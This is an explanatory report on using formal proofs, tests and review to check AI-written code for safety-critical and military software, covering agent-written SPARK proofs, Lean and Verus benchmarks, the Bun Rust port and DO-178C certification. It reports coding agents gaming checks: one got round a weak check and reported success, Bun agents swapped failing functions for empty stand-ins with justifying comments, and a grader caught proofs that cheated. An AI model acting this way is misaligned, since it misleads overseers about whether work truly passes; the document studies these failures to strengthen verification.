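### DARPA's programmes

In 2003, German wrote that military aircraft programmes had not widely adopted formal methods. Some aircraft then entering service dated from the late 1970s, when the tools barely existed. Newer aircraft relied on commercial components, for which the civil authorities did not require proof.

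DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up the problem because of cyberattacks. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which started in 2012, paid researchers to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The helicopter used seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs separate from one another and has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Attackers hired by DARPA started with control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer and failed to break into the rest.

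The HACMS researchers proved only the parts of the onboard software that kept the rest separate, so older code could stay as long as it couldn't interfere with anything critical. This defends well against an intruder, but it doesn't show that the flight controls respond correctly to a gust of wind. The work was also slow. The original proof of seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines, or about two lines per person-day.

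A later DARPA programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), focused on designing security into a system before anyone writes the code. PROVERS, which followed in the 2020s, aims to let programmers with no training in formal methods keep proofs valid as they change the code. In 2025 DARPA was working with the armed services to apply tools of this kind to existing military systems.

Proof is still optional for most American weapon software in 2026. MIL-STD-882E does not require it even at index 1, the most critical level, and DO-178C only allows it as a replacement for some tests. If PROVERS succeeds, proof could become practical for software like Aegis, which the Navy wants to be able to update within days.

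## AI agents that write code with proofs

Proof was expensive on projects like SHOLIS because specialists had to write the contracts and deal by hand with whatever the tools could not prove. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps, can now do much of this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes how agents wrote and proved a collection of security software in SPARK, the language used for SHOLIS and Tokeneer. Philipp works for secunet, a German security firm.

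### What the agents built

The collection has 77,700 lines of code and includes encryption routines, the protocols behind secure websites and remote logins, a certificate authority, and a chat client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. SPARK's prover discharged 49,280 verification conditions, and Philipp ran 1,600 tests.

For each module, the agent started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It wrote tests, then contracts, then the code, and ran the tests and the prover. If a proof obligation failed, the agent had to work out whether the code was wrong, a contract was missing or the prover had reached its limits. It wrote proofs in Isabelle, an interactive prover, for the few obligations the automatic tools could not settle. Philipp gave general direction, chose between alternatives and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof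 steps. He began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

The strength of the proofs varies a lot between modules:

| Module | Lines (thousands) | Obligations | What the prover established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | 33.1 | 34,820 | Correct results for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 6.7 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
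| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 15.0 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | Correct reading of certificates and requests; no run-time errors in the rest |
| SSH, for remote logins | 3.8 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map, for looking up stored values | 1.8 | 5,039 | Correct results |

People, not agents, wrote the hash map. It has 2 per cent of the lines but 10 per cent of the proof obligations, so the number of obligations is a poor measure of how much software the agents proved. The agents proved full correctness only where the mathematics was simple enough to write down as a model. For every whole protocol and every encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, they proved little more than that the code can't overflow a number, read outside an array or use a value before setting it.

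Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For one of them, FrodoKEM, a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable program with the same kind of proof. The agent needed roughly six hours of supervision, which is 40 times less, or about 20 times less when review and building up the agent's instructions are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, since it covers one module and one beginner. It also can't be compared with German's estimate of five proved lines per person-day, because that estimate was for proof against a full mathematical specification.

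### An encoder that worked for one size

FrodoKEM lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. The sender hides a short random message in a grid of 64 numbers. The message is 128 bits long in the smallest parameter set and 192 or 256 bits in the larger ones, so each number carries 2, 3 or 4 bits of it.

The agent wrote an encoder that always used 2 bits, which leaves room for only half of the message with the largest set. The prover still proved every obligation, because the obligations covered only run-time errors, and storing 2 bits where 4 belong doesn't cause an overflow. The encoder also passed the smallest set's official tests, which pair fixed inputs with known answers. Only the tests for the larger sets revealed the defect.

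Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. It might be more accurate to say nobody had specified the encoder's output, since the proof for this module did not cover it. A fuller contract would have helped only if it gave the right number of bits for each set. If the agent had written that contract from the same misreading of the standard, it would have proved that the encoder always uses 2 bits.

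### Two fields in the wrong order

When an SSH connection opens, the two computers agree on a shared secret K, and each calculates a digest H of the opening exchange. They then derive several keys for encrypting and authenticating the traffic, with a different letter X for each key. To get a key, they join four values in a fixed order and apply a hash function:

```
The standard:      HASH (K, H, X, session identifier)
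The agent's code:  HASH (K, X, H, session identifier)
```

Swapping H and X produces a different key. The prover discharged every proof obligation because none of them specified the order. The opening exchange also appeared to work because it depends on H, not on the derived keys. The defect appeared only when the agent's program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other developers, and the first packet decrypted incorrectly. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without errors because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

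An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each, and Philipp did not audit the generated tests separately. He suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing the results. Butler and Finelli object that separately written versions of a program may fail together, and this objection applies at least as strongly to agents built on the same model. Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read, which would make both of these defects show up as failed proof obligations.

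During the project, an agent also got round a weak check and reported success, which a human reviewer noticed.

### Finishing a whole repository

Philipp's account covers one project, in which the agents mostly wrote their own specifications. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeed when someone else provides the specifications. They translated parts of 43 real repositories into Lean, a language in which a small checker verifies every step of a proof. Thirteen of the repositories already had formal specifications, and 30 were ordinary Python projects. The translated parts contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, all of which people reviewed.

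In the main test, an agent had 90 minutes to write the functions of one repository and prove every specification. In another version, which sounds easier, the agent received working code and had to write only the proofs.

| Model | Repositories finished, code and proofs | Repositories finished, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
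| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent proved 87 per cent of the specifications but finished only 63 per cent of the repositories. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove. The hard specifications depend on facts about the whole program that the agent must discover and prove first. In the other runs that involved writing code, agents proved 84 per cent of the specifications that needed no supporting facts of this kind, but 51 per cent of those that relied on a chain of four or more. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so their scores partly reflect speed.

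The choice of programs is a more serious limit for embedded software. Ye and colleagues left out protocols in which several processes run at once or timing matters, which excludes much of what a radar or missile computer does. They also found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code. The replacements met every specification but were less efficient, which could make a fire control program fail by producing the right answer too late.

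### When the agent writes the specification

Specifications are harder for agents to write than code, at least in small programs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The agents wrote them in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. To pass, a specification had to accept every valid case and reject every invalid one.

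Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 per cent. Three open models (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1) passed between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent.

A specification can be too weak to rule out wrong answers. For example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. If the postcondition requires only that the returned position holds a 20, it also accepts position 3, and the verifier will certify a program that gives the wrong answer. Other specifications in the trial left out assumptions about the input or rejected correct answers.

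The models could often write a correct program for a problem even when they got its specification wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could compare 187 of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong specifications with its ordinary Python code for the same problems, and 153 of those programs were correct. The same model was poor at checking its own work and accepted 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. The open models scored low partly because they had trouble with Verus itself, and many of their specifications did not compile. Even the best score may be too high, because the tests can reveal errors but cannot show that a specification has none.

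Ma, Mikek and colleagues' *SWE-Proof* (2026) found a similar weakness in software maintenance. Given 500 reported problems from real Python projects, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85 per cent without a formal specification and 95 per cent with a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none. Only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit, and the paper's breakdown by outcome implies about 43 per cent. Usually the specification covered only part of the required behaviour.

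The 95 per cent figure is probably a best case, because the AI pipeline Ma and colleagues used had access to the known solution while it wrote the correct specifications. An engineer who specifies a program before it exists has no solution to consult.

### What a passed proof meant in the Lean audit

People write faulty specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications wrong, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

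*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints one of CLEVER's specifications, for the area of a triangle with a given side and height. It should require the area to be zero if the side is zero, and otherwise require twice the area divided by the side to equal the height. Because brackets are missing, both requirements apply only when the side is zero, so the specification requires nothing for any real triangle. If the side is 2 and the height is 3, a program may return 999 instead of 3 and still have a valid proof.

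In one part of the audit, three agents wrote their own specification, code and proof for each problem. Sosso and colleagues counted the successes in three ways. The last two columns leave out four problems that other faults in the benchmark made impossible.

| Model | Proof passes the checker (of 161) | Specification also judged a valid reading (of 157) | Specification also proved equivalent to CLEVER's (of 157) |
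|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 154 | 151 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 155 | 142 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 118 | 38 |

A proof that passes the checker shows only that the code matches whatever specification the agent wrote. The next column adds a judgement that this specification fits the problem's description. The agents made these judgements themselves, but the researchers inspected Claude's and found them reliable. For the last column, the agent must instead formally prove that its specification is equivalent to CLEVER's.

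Most of the drop in the last column comes from errors in CLEVER's own specifications, because an agent can't prove a correct specification equivalent to a wrong one. For another 13 problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, often about unusual inputs, and the agents' reading differed from CLEVER's. The formal test can also accept a wrong specification, because two specifications that no program could satisfy count as equivalent. Claude passed this way on two faulty problems.

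The audit also tested whether trying to prove code correct exposes faults in the specification. Writing proofs had been a good way to find such faults on SHOLIS. When the agents wrote code to CLEVER's specifications, they noticed about half of the faulty ones. For many of the rest, they produced code and a valid proof. Claude did this for 34 faulty specifications, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24.

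A separate audit of the specification may do better. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, built 12 pairs of programs with specifications and proofs, one sound and one defective in each pair. All 24 passed their proofs, and the audits found all 12 defects without rejecting any of the sound versions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers constructed the pairs themselves.

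### Tying safety-critical Java to models

In June 2026, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for safety-critical software that doesn't require the AI system to write in a specialised language. Their system, FORGE, has a model write ordinary Java from a numbered list of requirements. Other tools translate the Java into a state machine, which describes the program's modes and the events that move it from one mode to another. From the Java and the state machine, they generate input for three verifiers:

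- **Dafny** checks each change of mode against a contract.
- **FDR4** searches for situations in which the program gets stuck or loops forever without responding.
- **Isabelle** proves that every mode has a next step and that certain conditions always hold.

If a verifier fails, FORGE traces the failure to a place in the Java code and tells the model what to correct.

The team tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for gas leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. All 15 runs passed the three verifiers within two or three rounds, while none of the 30 single attempts did.

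The second figure makes the feedback look more useful than it was. In 11 of the 30 attempts the Java did not compile, and in another 10 it contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. A better comparison is a set of 15 further runs in which the model saw compilation and translation errors but not the verifiers' results. All 15 programs still failed at least one verifier.

A change that gets a program past the verifiers doesn't always make it safer. Isabelle rejected the gas-detecting robot's final mode, in which the robot has finished its work and does nothing. Wei and colleagues describe that behaviour as benign. The model added an idle step, which allowed the proof to succeed.

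A more basic weakness is that FORGE derives its contracts from the Java code. If the model wrote the wrong distance for avoiding an obstacle, the same wrong distance would probably appear in the contract, and the proof would pass. Another check links each requirement to the code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it detects only missing code, not incorrect code. They also have not shown that the state machine is always equivalent to the Java code. They claim only to produce evidence for a human engineer to review, yet they count it as an advantage that developers never have to read the formal models, where a reviewer could see what the verifiers checked.

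### Whether a proof makes the author irrelevant

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives a general argument for relying on proof. Reading 5,000 lines of an agent's code is slow, and people miss things. If the agent also supplies a proof, and a small trusted program checks it, engineers need to read only the specification, which might have 25 lines. On this view, it makes no difference who or what wrote the code. The argument has four premises:

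1. The specification is right.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof.
3. The proof rests on no unstated assumptions about the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot alter the check.

The evidence is strongest for the checker's soundness. None of the defects Philipp describes arose because the prover accepted a false proof. As on SHOLIS, though, the proof does not cover the compiler.

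The premise that the specification is right has the least support. Agents often get specifications wrong, and the human-written specifications in CLEVER were wrong for half of its problems. Specifications can also be long. On SHOLIS, the contracts and similar material were about three-quarters as long as the code, which is too much for anyone to review in an afternoon.

The author of the code arguably doesn't matter when somebody else writes the specification, even though people and agents both write bad ones. But when one agent writes both the specification and the code, it can misread the standard the same way in both, and the proof will still succeed. This was the usual arrangement in Philipp's collection, with human review as the safeguard. Vero is closer to the first case, because people had settled the specifications before the agents started.

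Proofs often rest on unstated assumptions, but engineers can state many of them. An encryption program can be correct and still leak its key to someone who measures how long it runs, so Philipp used separate tools to test the timing. His program also relied on code outside the proof for random numbers and network connections. Ma and colleagues wrote down what they assumed about each existing function and tested those assumptions on many inputs, a practice worth copying.

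Preconditions need the same attention, because they state what the proof assumes. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification that classified every sample output correctly, but its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. A contract for the patrol boat's alarm that applied only to ranges below zero would have the same flaw, and any program would satisfy it. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models make this mistake.

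Engineers can prevent an agent from altering the check, but this protection isn't automatic. Vero's grader copies only the parts the agent is allowed to write into a fresh copy of the repository, and rejects proofs that rely on untrusted assumptions. Of the specifications the best agent failed, the grader rejected 14 per cent for cheating. *RAIN* (2026) describes a system that generates proofs for the checker Rocq. Even after a proof passes Rocq, a separate program must confirm that the agent proved the original statement. Philipp relied on written instructions and human review, which offer weaker protection.

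If people write and validate the specification, state the assumptions, and run the checker where the agent can't reach it, they have no reason to trust a proved property less because an agent wrote the code. Freedom from run-time errors is the easiest property to treat this way, because it needs almost no specification. The FrodoKEM encoder and the SSH key derivation were both proved free of such errors.

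## AI-written code checked by tests and human review

Most teams don't prove their code correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They run tests and have a colleague review each change before merging it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote a large program called Bun in 11 days in May 2026 under checks of this kind, with Sumner as the one engineer in charge. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used, so his account is not neutral.

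Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. It is not safety-critical, because if it crashes, someone restarts a web server or a programming tool, and Bun's maintainers can publish a fix within days. But it has a very large test suite, so the port gives a good idea of what tests can catch.

### How the agents moved Bun to Rust

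The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must make sure memory gets released. Many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it, or released it twice. In most Rust code, the compiler rejects such mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to rewrite Bun by hand. Instead, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once. Using the model cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

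The work went through five stages:

1. **Rules.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common Zig patterns, and the model wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of stored data.
2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files, so that Sumner could find problems with the method cheaply.
3. **Translation.** Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for defects, and another applied the corrections.
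4. **Compilation.** The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. **Testing.** They corrected the code until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case the code compiled and looked plausible, but the agents noticed that it called a library function to close a communication channel, then released the channel's memory before the library had finished.

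When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the work-arounds. He told the reviewers to reject any work-around that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work instead of repairing the code himself. The Shuttle team had a similar habit of correcting the process that had let a fault through.

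### What the tests could and could not show

On Linux, Bun's test suite has 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old version and the new one. Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. He confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

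These tests were better evidence than the ones in Philipp's security software, where agents wrote both the tests and the code. Bun's suite existed before the port, so an agent could not build the same misunderstanding into the tests and the code. A port can also be checked against the old program, while new software has no such standard. But agents may copy the old program's defects too, and in at least one place they did.

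By 8 July, people had found 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one. The team had corrected all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes several:

| What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|
| Some web pages stopped updating during development | A check contained a call that did necessary work. Zig always runs such a call, but Rust removed the whole check from release builds |
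| Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes | The old code ignored the last byte, while its Rust replacement treated it as a fatal error |
| Bun crashed on very large projects | An agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048, which cut the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
| A stray letter appeared after package names | The Rust code looked for colour markers after inserting the names, and the Zig code did so before |

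The crash on large projects resembles the Patriot's clock error because both defects stay hidden until the system runs for longer, or on more data, than the testers tried. Evidently no test came near 270,272 long file names, and even a million successful checks provide little evidence about a limit that none of them reaches. Sumner also gives no figure for structural coverage, so readers can't tell how much of the code the tests ran.

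Some people were using the Rust version before its first numbered release. Anthropic put it into its programming tool Claude Code on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on its servers, had struggled with memory leaks in the old version and with database connections that didn't recover after a pause. When it tested the Rust version for these problems, both were gone.

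The numbered release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed corrections for at least nine regressions in it. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, and a common command for deleting a folder failed. These were escaped defects, but it is unclear from the notes whether the port caused them. Bun 1.4 also contained many new features and, by Bun's count, fixes for more than 2,900 issues. The day after 1.4.1 came out, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) listed corrections for two regressions that had first appeared in 1.4.1 and so came from later work.

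The port was probably an improvement for Bun's users. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test, after preparing the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. The same record would be much more worrying in a weapon, because a request that ends early is a nuisance on a web server, but in a missile battery it could mean losing a message from another radar.

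### Generated code and the MISRA rules

Embedded software makers also restrict which language features their programmers may use. DO-178C requires developers to follow a coding standard, and one common choice is MISRA C++, which began in the car industry. It forbids constructs that are legal but easy to get wrong, such as storing −1 in a byte that cannot hold negative numbers, which silently turns it into 255.

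In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums and complies fully with MISRA. A checksum is a number sent with a message so the receiver can tell whether the data changed on the way. He then counted the MISRA violations with PC-lint Plus, a static analysis tool.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Compiled? |
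|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. But the totals make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of sample data, because the tool counted each number in the line separately.

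These results are dated. Umer used one prompt per chatbot, and every model whose version he names has since been replaced by a newer one. A current coding agent can also run the analysis tool itself and revise the code until the tool reports no violations. Umer tried one such correction by hand, giving ChatGPT the wording of a rule it had broken, and it repaired the line. Violations of this kind are probably among the easier defects for agents to remove, because a tool identifies both the rule and the line. But a program can follow every MISRA rule and still calculate the wrong checksum.

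### More code than people can read

Sumner compared much of the new Bun code with the old by eye and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He can't have read all of the new code carefully in the time he had. The port added 1,009,272 lines. If a careful inspector reads 150 lines an hour, reading them all would take one inspector about 6,700 hours, or nearly four working years. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 520 such inspectors.

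Ordinary software companies have a milder form of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program. The company reached the goal in April 2026. By then, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

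| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If the first column covers the same months throughout, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

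A company could still have had people read every line carefully, but it would have had to give up part of the time that AI had saved. If every pull request were of median size, reading one developer's monthly output at 150 lines an hour would take about 18 hours, compared with 5 before. The real figure is probably higher, since a few very large changes can add a lot to the total.

Less human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to start correcting a bug in the same program than to start a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. Developers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the defect. A change like the one that caused the Patriot's clock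 error could have seemed to work for months at a site where people restarted the computer every day.

The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limit on AI spending and many new programs. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same months put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. But the total volume of changes put pressure on reviewers, regardless of how much of it AI caused.

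Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI software published by 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Maintainers approved such changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility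 for the code than when they came from core members.

Many developers now also use AI to review code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent had used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. Between 13 and 23 per cent had let AI produce comments without human involvement. Interviews suggest that developers adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, but the survey doesn't show that it solves this problem.

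Having people read less of the code is a loss for safety-critical software, because people reading code found most of the anomalies that German counted in military aircraft software. Whether AI reviewers can replace human reviewers depends partly on whether the AI reviewers miss the same defects as the AI system that wrote the code.

### Whether reviewers miss the same defects

Two reviewers for every change, as in the Bun port, sounds like strong protection. If each misses 10 per cent of defects and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 per cent. But some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose that a program has 100 defects, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are hard (the figures are invented):

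| Defects | Number | Chance that one reviewer misses each | Expected number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Hard | 10 | 82% | 6.7 |
| All | 100 | 10% on average | 6.8 |

Each reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall, but together they miss almost seven defects instead of one. This happens even if they never communicate, because they have trouble spotting the same defects.

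Separately written programs have the same weakness. Some designers of critical systems have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer, hoping that they will rarely be wrong at the same time. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 separately written versions of a program that determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. If two versions each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, they would fail together about once in a million. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

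A vote still corrects a failure that affects only one version, but their result means that engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail.

Copies of one AI model are likely to be less independent than separate programmers. They have the same training, so if the agent writing the code makes a mistake about how Rust behaves, the agent reviewing it may well make the same one. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewer removes one source of shared error but not this one. Independent verification on the Shuttle went further, with separate managers and an outside contractor.

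In the Bun port, two such reviewers examined every line in the translation stage, but 19 regressions still got through both the reviews and the tests. Shared training may not be why the reviewers missed them, because any reader would struggle to spot errors in code that looks right in both languages. Sumner doesn't say how many defects the reviewers caught, so the share they missed can't be calculated. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex was poor at judging its own work on specifications.

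A reviewing model from another company might miss different defects, but it was probably trained on much of the same public code. A team could measure the benefit of adding it by planting known defects in a program and recording which ones each model misses. If each model misses 20 per cent of the defects, and their misses are independent, about 4 per cent should get past both. If 15 per cent get past both, the second model adds little. The planted defects would have to resemble the ones that escape in practice, including errors in timing and units.

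### Whether AI makes extra versions worthwhile

The strongest argument for writing several versions is now the price. At the cost of the Bun port, three complete versions would take about $495,000 in model fees, while Sumner thought that writing one version by hand would take three engineers a year. A team that took up Philipp's idea of comparing several agents' work could also vary the models, the programming languages and the people who write the instructions.

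But the Bun figure leaves out much of what a new program would need. Bun's agents had a working program to copy and a test suite that had taken years to build. For new software, someone would have to write the specification and the tests, and every version would reproduce any error in the specification. If the specification set the patrol boat's alarm to sound at 500 metres, and that left the crew too little time, all three versions would sound too late. Correct versions can also disagree in a vote because of small differences in rounding. If one version puts a boat at 499.9 metres and another puts it at 500.1, only the first sounds the alarm.

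Comparing versions may be more useful during development, when engineers can investigate disagreements and nobody's safety depends on the vote. Bun's developers could run the Zig and Rust versions on thousands of real projects and examine every difference in the results. This would probably have revealed the stray letter after package names and, if one of the projects was large enough, the limit on file names. It would not have revealed the defects that the agents copied from Zig.

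The source of the second version probably matters more than the number of versions. The swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program, for example, showed up only when it ran against OpenSSH, which other developers had written.

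## Certifying AI-written safety-critical code

The Rust version of Bun needed no outside approval before people used it, but an aircraft maker needs approval from an aviation authority, and for software it usually gets this by following DO-178C. The standard dates from 2011, long before language models could write usable programs, so engineers have to work out how its rules on requirements and tools apply to AI-written code.

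### A firing function written by a model

Suppose that the makers of the helicopter gun have a language model write the firing permission function, which they treat as level A, the most demanding level in DO-178C. They give the model two requirements. The gun must hold fire whenever the barrel is more than 12 degrees above the horizontal. Otherwise it must fire when the pilot or the gunner pulls a trigger. A sensor reports the barrel's angle every 10 milliseconds, and the function runs at the same rate. In simplified notation, the model writes:

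```
if a new angle has arrived then
   angle := new angle
   age := 0
else
   age := age + 10          (milliseconds)

fire := angle ≤ 12 and age ≤ 200
        and (pilot's trigger or gunner's trigger)
```

This works as long as the sensor works. But the requirements don't cover a missing reading, so the model added its own rule, which lets the program keep using the last angle for up to 200 milliseconds. Suppose that the turret can rise at 60 degrees per second and that shells can hit the rotor blades when the barrel is at 15 degrees or higher. If the sensor fails with the barrel at 12 degrees and rising, the barrel reaches 15 degrees after 50 milliseconds. The program permits firing for another 150 milliseconds, by which time the barrel could be at 24 degrees.

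### Derived requirements

The 200-millisecond limit is a *derived requirement*, one that comes from a design or coding decision instead of a higher-level requirement. Under DO-178C, developers must write down such requirements and pass them to the system's safety engineers, because a derived requirement can invalidate an earlier hazard analysis. The engineers would need to know the turret's speed and how often the sensor misses a report, neither of which is in the code. Given the turret's speed, they would cut the limit to less than 50 milliseconds. They would also check the rate of missed reports, since a very short limit could stop the gun when the crew needs it.

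Human programmers make unstated choices too. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* argues that AI makes the problem worse because a model makes dozens of these choices for each feature, about timeouts, retries, error handling and input limits, and records none of them unless a process captures them. Jama sells software for managing requirements and gives no measurement to support "dozens". Still, a programmer who is unsure how to handle a missing reading can ask a systems engineer, while a model told to finish the function will often just pick a number.

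The ordinary DO-178C checks might catch this choice. Testers write their tests from the requirements, and no requirement mentions a missing reading, so the coverage measurement would show that the condition "age ≤ 200" had never been false. Someone would have to explain that gap and would find the missing requirement. This stops working if the model also generates the tests from its own code. It would then probably include a test with an old reading, and coverage would reach 100 per cent, leaving no gap to lead anyone to the missing requirement.

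*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows a generated test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it passes whatever the function returns.

Coverage also depends on how the model writes the code. If it had used one line that fetches the most recently stored angle, the program would keep using an old reading indefinitely after the sensor stopped sending new ones, and there would be no untested branch to notice. A reviewer would have to ask what happens in that case. Requiring the model to list every number and fallback that isn't in the requirements would help, though someone would still have to compare the list with the code.

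### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers tool qualification, the evidence that a tool can be trusted enough to replace a check. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper by a user group for these standards, explains when qualification is needed. A tool needs it only if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody independently verifies the output. For example, a faulty compiler could ruin any program, but projects typically don't qualify their compilers because they test the compiled software anyway.

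The level of qualification depends on what the tool could get wrong and on the level of the software. The table applies the matrix in LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a supplier of testing tools, to a level A function:

| What the team lets the model do | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Write code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 |
| Review code, and use its approval to skip some other check as well | TQL-4 |
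| Review code in place of a person, with no other check dropped | TQL-5 |
| Write or review code, with everything it produces verified independently | None |

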